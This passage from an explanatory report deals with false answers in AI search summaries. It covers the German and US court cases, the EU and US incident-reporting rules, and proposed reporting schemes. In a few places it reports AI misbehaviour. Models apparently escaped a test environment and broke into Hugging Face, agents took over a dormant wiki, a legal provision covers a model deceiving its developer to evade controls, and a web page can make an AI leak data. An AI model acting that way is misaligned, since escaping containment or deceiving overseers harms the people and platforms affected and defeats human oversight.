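On 28 May 2026 the court barred Google from repeating eight accusations against the parent company and seven against the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. News of the ruling spread only in June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June. The court refused to ban two further statements, including one about selling subscriptions by disreputable means, according to the official German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026). The publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

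The main legal question was whose statement the summary was. German law distinguishes a direct infringer, who makes an unlawful statement, from an indirect one, who helps to spread someone else's statement. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated a search engine as an indirect infringer for its ordinary results. A search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, and people could hardly use the internet without one, so it has to act only when someone reports a violation that is obvious at first glance. Vetrugno (2026) comments in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich case applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

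Google argued that the older rule also covered AI Overviews. The court disagreed on each of the main points.

| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The feature only displays information from other sites | It had its own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained |
| Google has to act only on obvious violations | Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, so it can check less obvious cases as well |
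| Readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly | The summary made sense on its own, and nothing in it suggested that it was unreliable |
| The text no longer appears, so an injunction is unnecessary | The danger of repetition remains |

On the third point, the judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the headline. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is a strong answer, because Google promotes AI Overviews as a quicker way to find information and so can't easily argue in court that sensible people verify them.

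The fourth point bears on the practice of blocking single answers. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the court considered it insufficient to switch off one AI answer, because an opaque system could produce similar text again at any time. The reworded liver queries and the next-year error suggest that the court was right about this.

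The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The websites had never made the accusation, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google was not responsible either, a false statement could damage a company without anyone having to withdraw it. The judges added that people need search engines to navigate the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

A German court ruled that free speech did not protect Google from liability for false claims in an AI summary. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the court's view that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" rather than anybody's conviction. Techdirt considers the judgment a big problem for Google because no company can make AI answers completely accurate, and suggests that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if higher courts agree.

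That prediction may be too pessimistic, because the court expected Google only to compare its statements with their source pages. The audits automated this kind of grounding check. It would probably have caught the accusations in this case, because the cited article was about someone else, but it would not catch a lie that a summary copied accurately from a website.

Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It announced an appeal. In a statement to The Decoder, it repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", the argument the court had just rejected (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in June. The injunction is preliminary and comes from a regional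 court, so higher courts could still reach a different conclusion.

### Other German rulings

A court in Aachen soon applied the same reasoning to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The plaintiff, a doctor, had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him about a search for his name together with "Freistellung", German for release from one's duties. AI Mode's answer described him as suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment cases. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), all of this concerned a different former professor.

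The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either. On 24 September the court banned three versions of the text, citing the Munich decision and Google's refusal to act on an error it knew about.

The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have discovered that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may have been true here, but it is a poor general method. OpenAI's experience shows that a model can be too ready to agree with its user, and such a model would also accept a false complaint from someone who wanted an accurate report of a conviction removed. Google would do better to have a person or a separate system check the sources, which in this case described another man.

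Two other German courts decided in Google's favour. In the earlier case, plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected their application on 10 September 2025 because the summary was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But the judges considered it entirely possible that a summary with a false statement could break competition law, since people who read a summary are less likely to click through to websites.

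The other case, LG Berlin II (2026), was decided on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company complained that AI Overviews recommended cheap imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the application. As SKW Schwarz explains, the test in trademark law is whether Google used the brand names to promote its own goods or services, and Google doesn't sell perfume. The Berlin summaries also closely followed the ordinary search results, and each statement linked to the result that supported it.

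SKW Schwarz does not think the Munich and Berlin decisions necessarily conflict. It reads them as suggesting that a summary is more likely to count as the company's own statement the further it moves from its sources and the more it evaluates or advises. If that is right, German liability depends partly on how closely a summary follows its sources. Google may then face less risk for faithfully summarizing a bad page than for inventing a connection between two companies. The line is far from settled, because the Munich court also objected to the summary's independent wording and structure, which nearly every AI Overview has.

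### Defamation suits in North America

American plaintiffs have brought similar cases, which have moved more slowly. Wolf River Electric, a solar power contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The attorney general had in fact sued other businesses in the solar industry. After the parties argued over which court should hear the case, a federal judge returned it to the Minnesota state courts.

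Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its AI models generated false claims that he had committed serious crimes, including sexual assault. His suit mainly concerns chatbots and models for developers, not the summaries above search results. Google lost its attempt to end the case on 24 July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports, but the decision does not settle whether Google defamed him.

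Both plaintiffs have to prove more than a false statement. An American company or private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure, as Starbuck may well be, has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A language model doesn't know things in the sense this rule assumes, so plaintiffs are likely to focus on what the company's staff knew. A dated complaint is useful evidence of that. Google can hardly claim that it had no reason for doubt if it received a complaint and kept showing the same accusation.

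California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether anybody could have foreseen it. For a rare wrong answer, foreseeability could become the main argument, and the company's test results would then matter a great deal.

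### What court records reveal about notice

The German judgments contain something that hardly any of the other cases do: dates for when Google was told and what it did next.

| Date in 2026 | What the plaintiffs did or saw | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | The Munich publishers found two false summaries | |
| 2 February | Their lawyer sent a letter and an email, then used Google's online form | Replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed to the form |
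| 10 February | A similar summary appeared | |
| 24 February | | Asked for more information |
| 28 August | The Aachen doctor wrote to Google | Replied that it would take no action |
| 15 September | His lawyer sent a warning letter | Did not remove the text |

The Munich publishers waited 22 days before Google asked them for more information, and the false accusation was still appearing on the eighth day. Google clearly refused the doctor's request. These delays are hard to explain by the rarity of the queries, since by then Google had the query, the text and the reason the text was wrong. The Munich court found that Google had not compared the summary with its sources even after the complaint.

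Before the judgment, the Munich answer changed. New versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, the opposite of the original accusation. Google said the old text had disappeared through a machine learning revision and argued that this fulfilled its duty to check. The judgment does not date the change or establish that the complaint caused it. The answer could have improved for unrelated reasons and might later have reverted.

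The judgments also do not settle what Google owes someone who has not complained. The Munich court considered whether the duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained. The Aachen doctor had also complained, twice. A court could therefore still rule differently on a false summary that nobody has reported.

The records also leave out much of what an engineer would want to know, including how many people saw the accusations, when they first appeared, and whether Google's tests had ever mixed up two names in a similar way. German courts decide urgent applications like these quickly, mainly on documents that the parties choose to submit. American plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents before a trial, so the Starbuck and Wolf River cases may eventually reveal more. The antitrust case against Google has already made public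 an internal draft about AI Overviews, though the draft is not very informative. A settlement would probably keep most such material private.

Most errors in AI search summaries will never reach a court this way. The Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor could sue because a summary had made false statements about them, which they could prove with a screenshot. The advice to avoid fat was not about any particular person. To sue over it, a patient would have to show that they had read it, followed it and become sicker as a result, probably months later and without a copy of the answer. Pancreatic Cancer UK could explain why the advice was wrong, but the summary had not damaged its reputation, so the charity had no comparable claim.

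## What incident databases and reporting laws record

Public databases may still record failures that never reach a court. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group related reports into numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically and classifies them with AI. The European Union and California also require some AI developers to report serious failures to the authorities, but almost none of the known errors in AI search summaries would qualify.

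### Incident 693

The AI Incident Database records the errors of May 2024 as a single entry, *Incident 693*, with seven press reports. Its description mentions glue on pizza, misleading health advice and the false claim that Barack Obama was the first Muslim US president, but not the advice to eat rocks. Three of the seven headlines are about glue. Another report covers a different feature, video search, which made a factual error in a demonstration at Google's developer conference. The database tags the last report, a New York Times article about Google's repairs, as a response.

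Counting entries gives one failure and counting reports gives seven, but neither number measures how many different answers were wrong or how many people saw them.

The entry's date, 14 May 2024, can also mislead. It is the day of the conference, but the glue and rocks screenshots only began to spread about a week later. Google announced its repairs on 30 May, so a reader relying on the entry would think they took 16 days, roughly twice as long as they did.

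The database groups failures with the same causes, harms and AI system as variants of the first one reported, which sensibly keeps a popular product from filling the index with near-identical entries. But the rocks answer came from a copied satirical article and the glue answer from an unlabelled forum joke, so an engineer would need different tests to find each failure.

One advantage of variants is that, unlike new incidents, they don't require a report published elsewhere. Colin McMillen could have added the second glue answer as a variant in June 2024 without waiting for a journalist to write about it.

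Sometimes one entry covers several companies. Incident 1205, from September 2025, is about false claims after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Perplexity and Grok reportedly told users that he was alive, and an AI Overview allegedly placed him on a Ukrainian list of "enemies". The AI Incident Database has separate index pages for "Google", "Google AI" and "Google AI overview". The "Google AI" page lists only this incident, so someone who looked there would miss the entry about an AI Overview recommending glue on pizza.

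### The OECD's entries

In May 2024, the OECD's monitor combined two unrelated subjects in one entry, *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety*, which covers the AI Overviews errors and a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. All 15 articles in the entry have Chinese headlines, although the AI Overviews had appeared in English to users in the United States. At least two of the articles are listed twice, under different outlets or headlines.

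The monitor classifies an event as an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. Its AI-written labels are inconsistent. For example, one article about the Purdue study is labeled an incident because wrong answers mislead programmers, while another article about the same study is labeled a hazard because it describes no harm yet.

The monitor also cannot reliably exclude fakes. Advice about dogs in hot cars and smoking during pregnancy carries the label "actual realized harm", but Google says the screenshots of those answers were fabricated.

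The January 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, lists injury and death as types of harm and calls the harm "realized and ongoing". But it bases this on experts' warnings that the advice could worsen health or raise mortality. No published account identifies a patient whom the summaries injured, so a count of the monitor's incidents shouldn't be used as a count of injuries. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

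Both collections help readers find press coverage, but they can hardly warn of a problem before the press does. The Patient Information Forum described the cancer and liver errors in May 2025, but the OECD's entry appeared eight months later, after the Guardian's investigation. A wrong answer that no reporter covers will usually not appear in either collection.

### What counts as serious in the EU

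The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar than the OECD's monitor. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which is a failure of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
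- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for search summaries because they can only harm people who act on them. The definition could cover a patient who stopped eating fat on a summary's advice and became too weak for treatment, but the same bad advice would not count if every reader ignored it.

The law doesn't make clear how serious the harm has to be. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. A search company would have even more trouble judging severity, since its logs don't record what happened to the reader.

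### Article 73 and its postponement

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or assisting the police, and types of products whose AI safety components can count as high-risk. General search summaries are on neither list.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets three maximum time limits for reporting an incident, all counted from when the company learns of it. The company must report sooner if it establishes that a causal link between its system and the incident is reasonably likely. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, come under a separate duty in Article 55.

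| Duty | Who has it | What happened | Latest report | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | No practical effect yet |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A death | 10 days | No practical effect yet |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No practical effect yet |
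| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |

Article 73 appears to have taken effect before the rules that define high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone those rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73 itself. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026.

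Article 73 seems to be in force, but no system yet counts as high-risk. Before the amendment passed, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. On either reading, Article 73 does not yet require anyone to report an incident.

The official guidance is also late. The European Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025, but its *AI Act* (2025), a notice of 26 September, only opened a consultation on a draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July 2026 amendment, still described the final version as unpublished.

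The draft lists early warning and prompt correction among the purposes of reporting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming single failures with a single cause. The article is mainly concerned with AI systems that interact with one another, but the second glue answer is a mild example of a similar problem, because the system repeated an error after journalists had written about it.

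One part of Article 73 would be valuable for search because it requires a company that has reported an incident to investigate it, and to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Google has often removed the bad answer instead.

### The duty that already applies

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, including models behind many chatbots and search summaries. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so Google's leading Gemini models almost certainly qualify.

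The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but Google has since moved AI Overviews to newer versions of Gemini. The Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover since August 2026.

This makes Article 55 the most relevant reporting duty for AI Overviews, but it covers only serious incidents, so Google would not have to report a summary just because it was wrong. If a French patient died after following a summary's advice and Google learned of it, Google would probably have to report the case.

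Developers can report more than the law demands. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about AI agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission didn't disclose when the report arrived or which article it was filed under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI submitted it promptly.

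Hennis also points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for these developers, mentions them three times. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks or reassess their safety measures. Google has signed the Code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. But an ordinary false answer about liver tests doesn't fall under any of the Code's four main systemic risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

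It can be unclear whether even dramatic events must be reported. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the breach as evidence that information-sharing rules need strengthening. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These discussions concern events very different from a wrong search summary.

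### Small harms that nobody adds up

To test how well reporting rules catch different kinds of failure, Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention and applied them to ten cases. Five cases warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three required no action.

One of the hardest cases was the sexual deepfakes people made with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Many of the images would have scored as moderately harmful on their own. The criteria reflected the overall severity only because they allow incidents with a common root cause to be counted together. Gomez and colleagues found no working rule of this kind in the AI Act or California's law, but European financial rules already require banks to count related computer failures together.

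Suppose 200,000 people with abnormal liver results read an AI search summary that makes those results look normal. If one in 10,000 of them misses a diagnosis and becomes seriously ill as a result, the summary has seriously harmed 20 people. In Europe, each case might meet the definition of a serious incident. But the patients would fall ill in different years and see different doctors, so probably nobody would connect the cases.

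Gomez and colleagues call continuing harm of this sort a "standing condition". It has no clear beginning or end, so a law triggered by an event may never apply. Their own criteria are also hard to apply to such cases, because a continuing harm would either trigger alerts constantly or never be reported to the authorities.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers AI Overviews more directly. It applies special rules to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. Their owners must assess systemic risks from the design and use of the service, including risks to public health, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

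Because AI Overviews are part of Google Search, the assessments have to cover them. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act supports this reading. Under the amendment, regulators' "first point of entry" for AI built into a very large search engine consists of these assessments, the resulting measures and the outside audits.

An assessment must cover whether summaries could damage public health, but unlike an incident report, it doesn't have to list the wrong summaries that users saw. Google's first assessment dates from 2023, before AI Overviews reached the EU, so it could not draw on European experience with the feature. A later assessment could fully satisfy the law without mentioning specific errors, such as a wrong range for a liver test.

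In March 2024 the Commission had already requested information from Google Search, Bing and six other services about the risks of generative AI, including "hallucinations". That May, it threatened to fine Microsoft for not supplying enough information about Bing's AI features. In January 2026 it opened proceedings over Grok on X, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions, though the immediate concern was sexualised images rather than false answers.

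The amendment also makes the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems built into very large search engines. It can inspect offices, order a company to keep data, demand access to a system and act on a complaint. A charity could therefore complain about AI Overviews, but it would have to point to a breach of the Act, and a false answer alone isn't obviously one. The two sets of regulators can use information that a company hands over under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

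### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also send reports to the office.

According to Gomez and colleagues, a single incident generally has to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, before a developer must report it. The law also counts only harm that the model causes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Some incidents have a lower threshold. A developer may have to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls,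 even if nobody has been hurt, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

False answers in search would almost never meet these conditions. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The glue advice was on Reddit and the rocks advice was on ResFrac's website, so both fit the exclusion quite well.

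New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and both thresholds are far above the known harm from any search summary. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the Act closer to California's law.

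### The companies' own channels

For most people who spot a wrong summary, the practical option is to report it to the company. Google puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under AI Overviews and lets users add a comment. This is quick and can give engineers both the query and the summary. But Google doesn't publish the complaints, so a charity can't find out whether many other people have reported the same error.

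Google's legal removal form is for illegal content, such as defamation or privacy violations. The Munich publishers used it, and a person whom a summary falsely calls a criminal could too. The British Liver Trust would struggle to use it, because giving women the test limits for men isn't obviously illegal.

In October 2025, Google launched a bug bounty programme for its AI products, including Search. It pays outsiders who find security problems, such as a way to make an AI system leak private data or take actions its user didn't want, but it does not pay for reports of false answers. Google directs complaints about generated content to the feedback button instead, saying its safety teams can use that feedback to diagnose the model's behaviour.

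Under this rule, a researcher gets a reward for showing that a web page can make Google's AI leak an email, but not for showing that the AI gives cancer patients wrong dietary advice. The rule makes some sense, because if Google paid for every wrong summary, people could earn money just by typing strange questions.

### Three cases under the rules

Not all of the laws discussed here applied when the cases happened, and some of the cases happened outside the EU. For the table, each failure is therefore assumed to have occurred in December 2026, in a place where the law applies, and with the same known consequences.

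| Channel | Glue on pizza | Liver tests | False tsunami all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Possible, not required | Possible; required if the company links it to serious harm | Possible, not required |
| Digital Services Act | General risk assessment required, no report on the case | General risk assessment required, no report on the case | General risk assessment required, no report on the case |
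| California's SB 53 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Feedback to the company | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Google's legal removal form | Excluded unless the answer breaks a law | Excluded unless the answer breaks a law | Excluded unless the answer breaks a law |
| Google's bug bounty | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
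| AI Incident Database | Possible, and it has an entry | Possible | Possible |

This result is mostly reasonable for the glue answer. Nearly everyone could see it was absurd, and a government office would gain little from a separate notice about every silly recipe. It would be more useful to know about the underlying pattern of forum jokes turning into advice, but none of these laws requires a company to report a pattern that hasn't caused serious harm.

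The liver answer is more troubling because readers can't see the error and the harm may take years to appear. It would be difficult to argue that AI Overviews is a medical device when it interprets blood tests, and that high-risk rules should therefore apply. The classification depends largely on what the maker intends the product for, and Google offers AI Overviews as a general search feature. Even if the argument succeeded, Article 73 limits reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the separate rules for devices.

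The tsunami answer had the greatest potential for sudden harm. A false all-clear on a crowded coast could kill more than 50 people, but Grok's answer killed nobody. SB 53 would probably not apply even if more than 50 people had died, because a mistaken statement about a warning is not one of the causes of catastrophe the law lists. In the EU, a single death could require xAI to report under Article 55, but the company would first have to find out that the person had asked Grok before going back to the beach.

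## What reporting would have caught the failures earlier

Most of these laws require a company to report only after serious harm. Several researchers and public bodies have proposed schemes that would collect reports sooner. They disagree mainly about who should have to report and whether an error should be reported before it has hurt anyone.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes an OECD form meant for anyone from a government to an ordinary user. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The lowest severity is "hazard", so the form accepts errors that have not hurt anyone. But the product's version and the steps to reproduce the error are optional, and there is no separate item for what the user typed. Someone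 could complete the mandatory items with "Google gave wrong advice about liver tests" and a link to a news story, which would give an engineer little to work with.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes requiring companies to report near misses as well as incidents, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other car is at the intersection. Reporting hazards, or unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, would be voluntary, partly because too many reports could overwhelm the system. The paper also proposes a shorter reporting form for the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

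Near misses and hazards are hard to tell apart in search. A false tsunami all-clear is more like a near miss if someone on the beach reads and ignores it, and more like a hazard if only people far inland read it. The company would often have to guess which it was. If it counted every dangerous summary that anyone had seen as a near miss, it might have to file reports constantly.

Outsiders can also find a weakness before it causes an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite Longpre and colleagues (2025) among recent work on disclosing such flaws. They suggest that experts and red-teamers may need a separate reporting channel, because only they can see some flaws. Germain's invented hot dog contest is a good example, since nobody was hurt and Google's bug bounty doesn't cover false answers.

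Newer proposals focus more on making reports useful and getting companies to file them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose a short first report and follow-ups under the same number, with each entry marked as known, estimated or unknown. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests legal protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses, and public support for independent databases that could be used to check companies' reports. One of the assessment criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether authorities publish records of the incidents they receive and handle. A similar public record from Google would have shown what it did with the British charities' findings after receiving them in July 2025.

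### Near misses in aviation and side effects of medicines

Aviation has the best-known scheme for reporting near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976, and pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send it confidential reports. Before it existed, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident in October 1974 foreshadowed a TWA accident that December, but United had shared what it learned only within the company.

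Two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, remove names and may phone the reporter for details. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order the repair itself. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives pilots a good reason to report their own mistakes. It usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The FAA also had NASA receive the reports so that people would trust that they were anonymous. But Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme, and they expect that AI companies may also be hard to persuade.

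Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines has a different strength, finding patterns in many weak reports. *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, from the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, dates the scheme to 1964, after the thalidomide disaster. Patients and health professionals can report suspected side effects, and drug companies must do so by law.

Nobody has to prove that a medicine caused a reaction before reporting it. MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions* explains that each week a statistical program scores every combination of drug and reaction to find those reported unusually often compared with the rest of the database. Scientists and doctors then judge whether the link is likely to be real. For medicines under additional monitoring, they assess every report, since a single case might be important.

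### Why search is different

Pilots can report near-collisions because they usually notice them, and patients can report a rash because they can feel it. Someone who reads the wrong range for a liver test in an AI summary has no similar sign that something went wrong. A doctor may examine that person later but won't know what the search showed.

A medicine also stays the same from one patient to the next, but a summary can change between two searches a minute apart, so people have to save the evidence when they see an error. Search errors are easier to investigate than aviation incidents in one way, because investigators can repeat the same query a hundred times.

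The incentives also differ, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection from punishment, while a search user gains nothing by reporting Google's mistake. Any legal protection would have to go to the company. Under the FAA's model, it would exclude cases of actual harm and apply only if the company reported the mistake within ten days. Google took 22 days to ask the Munich publishers for more information, so it would probably not have qualified in that case.

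The most obvious objection to collecting user reports is their volume. If one in 10,000 of the 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews reported an error, there would be 200,000 reports a month. NASA received 106,087 in all of 2023. But most reports would not need their own investigation. NASA has issued about one alert for every 278 reports since 1976. A search company could automatically group complaints by query, cited page and disputed claim, so that reviewers would read one file about glue on pizza instead of, say, 50,000 separate complaints.

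Most user complaints would go to the company rather than a regulator. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A reporting scheme that relied on users writing to a regulator would miss most of the problems they notice, so companies would need to pass on the serious complaints.

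### A usable report

Someone who sees a bad summary could, in a few minutes, record most of what an investigator needs. The table shows a possible report on the liver-test case, using the labels that Sidhu and colleagues proposed. "Unknown" marks details that would have to come from the charity's or Google's files.

| Item | Entry for the liver tests | Place on the OECD form |
|---|---|---|
| Exact query | "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" (known) | No separate item |
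| Time | Early 2025 (estimated); exact time unknown | Date optional |
| Place and language | United Kingdom (estimated); English (known) | Country optional, no item for language |
| Full summary | Ranges that fit only adult men (known); exact text unknown | Can go under supporting material |
| Cited pages | Three American sources and one Indian source (known); addresses unknown | Can go under supporting material |
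| Product version | AI Overviews (known); version of Gemini unknown | Optional |
| Repeat runs | The Guardian reported the problem in January 2026, and "lft reference range" still produced a summary after the repair (known); number of attempts unknown | Optional, under steps to reproduce |
| What is wrong | Normal limits depend on sex, age and laboratory (known) | Mandatory description |
| Possible harm | A woman with an ALT result of 45 skips a follow-up (estimated); no confirmed injury | Mandatory: severity "hazard", type "physical" |

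An engineer needs the summary's full text to tell whether it left out a warning about women or put it where few people would read it, and the addresses of the cited pages to check whether the warning was there. For the repeat runs, a useful entry would be "four of five attempts gave the male range", because the engineer can also use that rate to decide how many times to test the repair.

People could use this form to report fake summaries as easily as real ones. One safeguard would be a reference number on every summary, which the company would have to look up in its logs and confirm or deny. Outsiders would still depend on the company's word, so whoever receives the report should also run the query as soon as possible. If the error doesn't reappear, the report should stay on file as unconfirmed. Comeau's time-zone report would have needed to be kept this way, because the summary was gone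 two days after she posted it.

Malicious reports are a different problem, because the reported summary may be real and correct. A fraudster could send hundreds of complaints about a summary that warns people about the fraud. A complaint should therefore start a check of the sources, not automatically remove the answer. If duplicates were also combined, as NASA does, the fraudster would gain little by sending so many.

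### Four ways to trigger a report

The documented cases suggest roughly when different people could have reported the failures. The table is inferred from the public record. Nobody has tested these triggers, and most of the time saved would depend on Google or xAI acting promptly.

| Trigger | Who knew first | Delay it might have saved | Cases it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by the author of a misused page | Black and Comeau, when they saw the summaries | Days at most, or up to 11 months for Cape Breton if Google had alerted Comeau | Liver tests, the wrong year, planted phone numbers |
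| Alert from a health charity or emergency agency | Charities, by spring 2025; the tsunami centre knew its warning was in force but not what Grok was telling people | About five months for the liver tests, or seven with an alert in May 2025; hours for the tsunami | Jokes, the wrong year, diseases without a charity |
| Cluster of user feedback | People who asked what year it was | Up to 12 weeks for the wrong year | Rocks before the publicity, liver tests, the pancreatic cancer diet |
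| Scheduled outside audit | Nobody until the auditors ran the query | 12 weeks or more for the wrong year; eight months or more for the liver tests | The tsunami, false claims about little-known people, most very rare queries |

Authors can spot errors based on their own jokes immediately, but their complaints come late because they first have to find the summary. The time-zone summary disappeared so soon after Comeau's post that a formal complaint could hardly have saved much time. Google could save more by telling site owners which questions their pages are being used to answer. If ResFrac had been told that its page was being used to answer "how many rocks should I eat each day", its staff would probably have seen the problem at once. Such notices wouldn't help against someone who had planted a false phone number and wanted the summary to repeat it.

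A complaint also does little good if the company can reject it, as Google did with the Aachen doctor's. Requiring the company to check the sources and give a reasoned answer by a deadline would have helped him more than another complaint form.

A deadline would also have helped the health charities. They had found the liver and pancreatic cancer errors by spring 2025, and their report reached Google in July. If Google had been given two weeks to answer, it might have corrected the liver answer by August 2025 instead of January 2026. If the charities had sent their findings in May, the correction could have come in June. But Google might have rejected the criticism, since in 2026 it still maintained that much of the disputed health information was not inaccurate. Even then, a written reply that summer would have let the charities publish the disagreement and ask other specialists to judge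 it.

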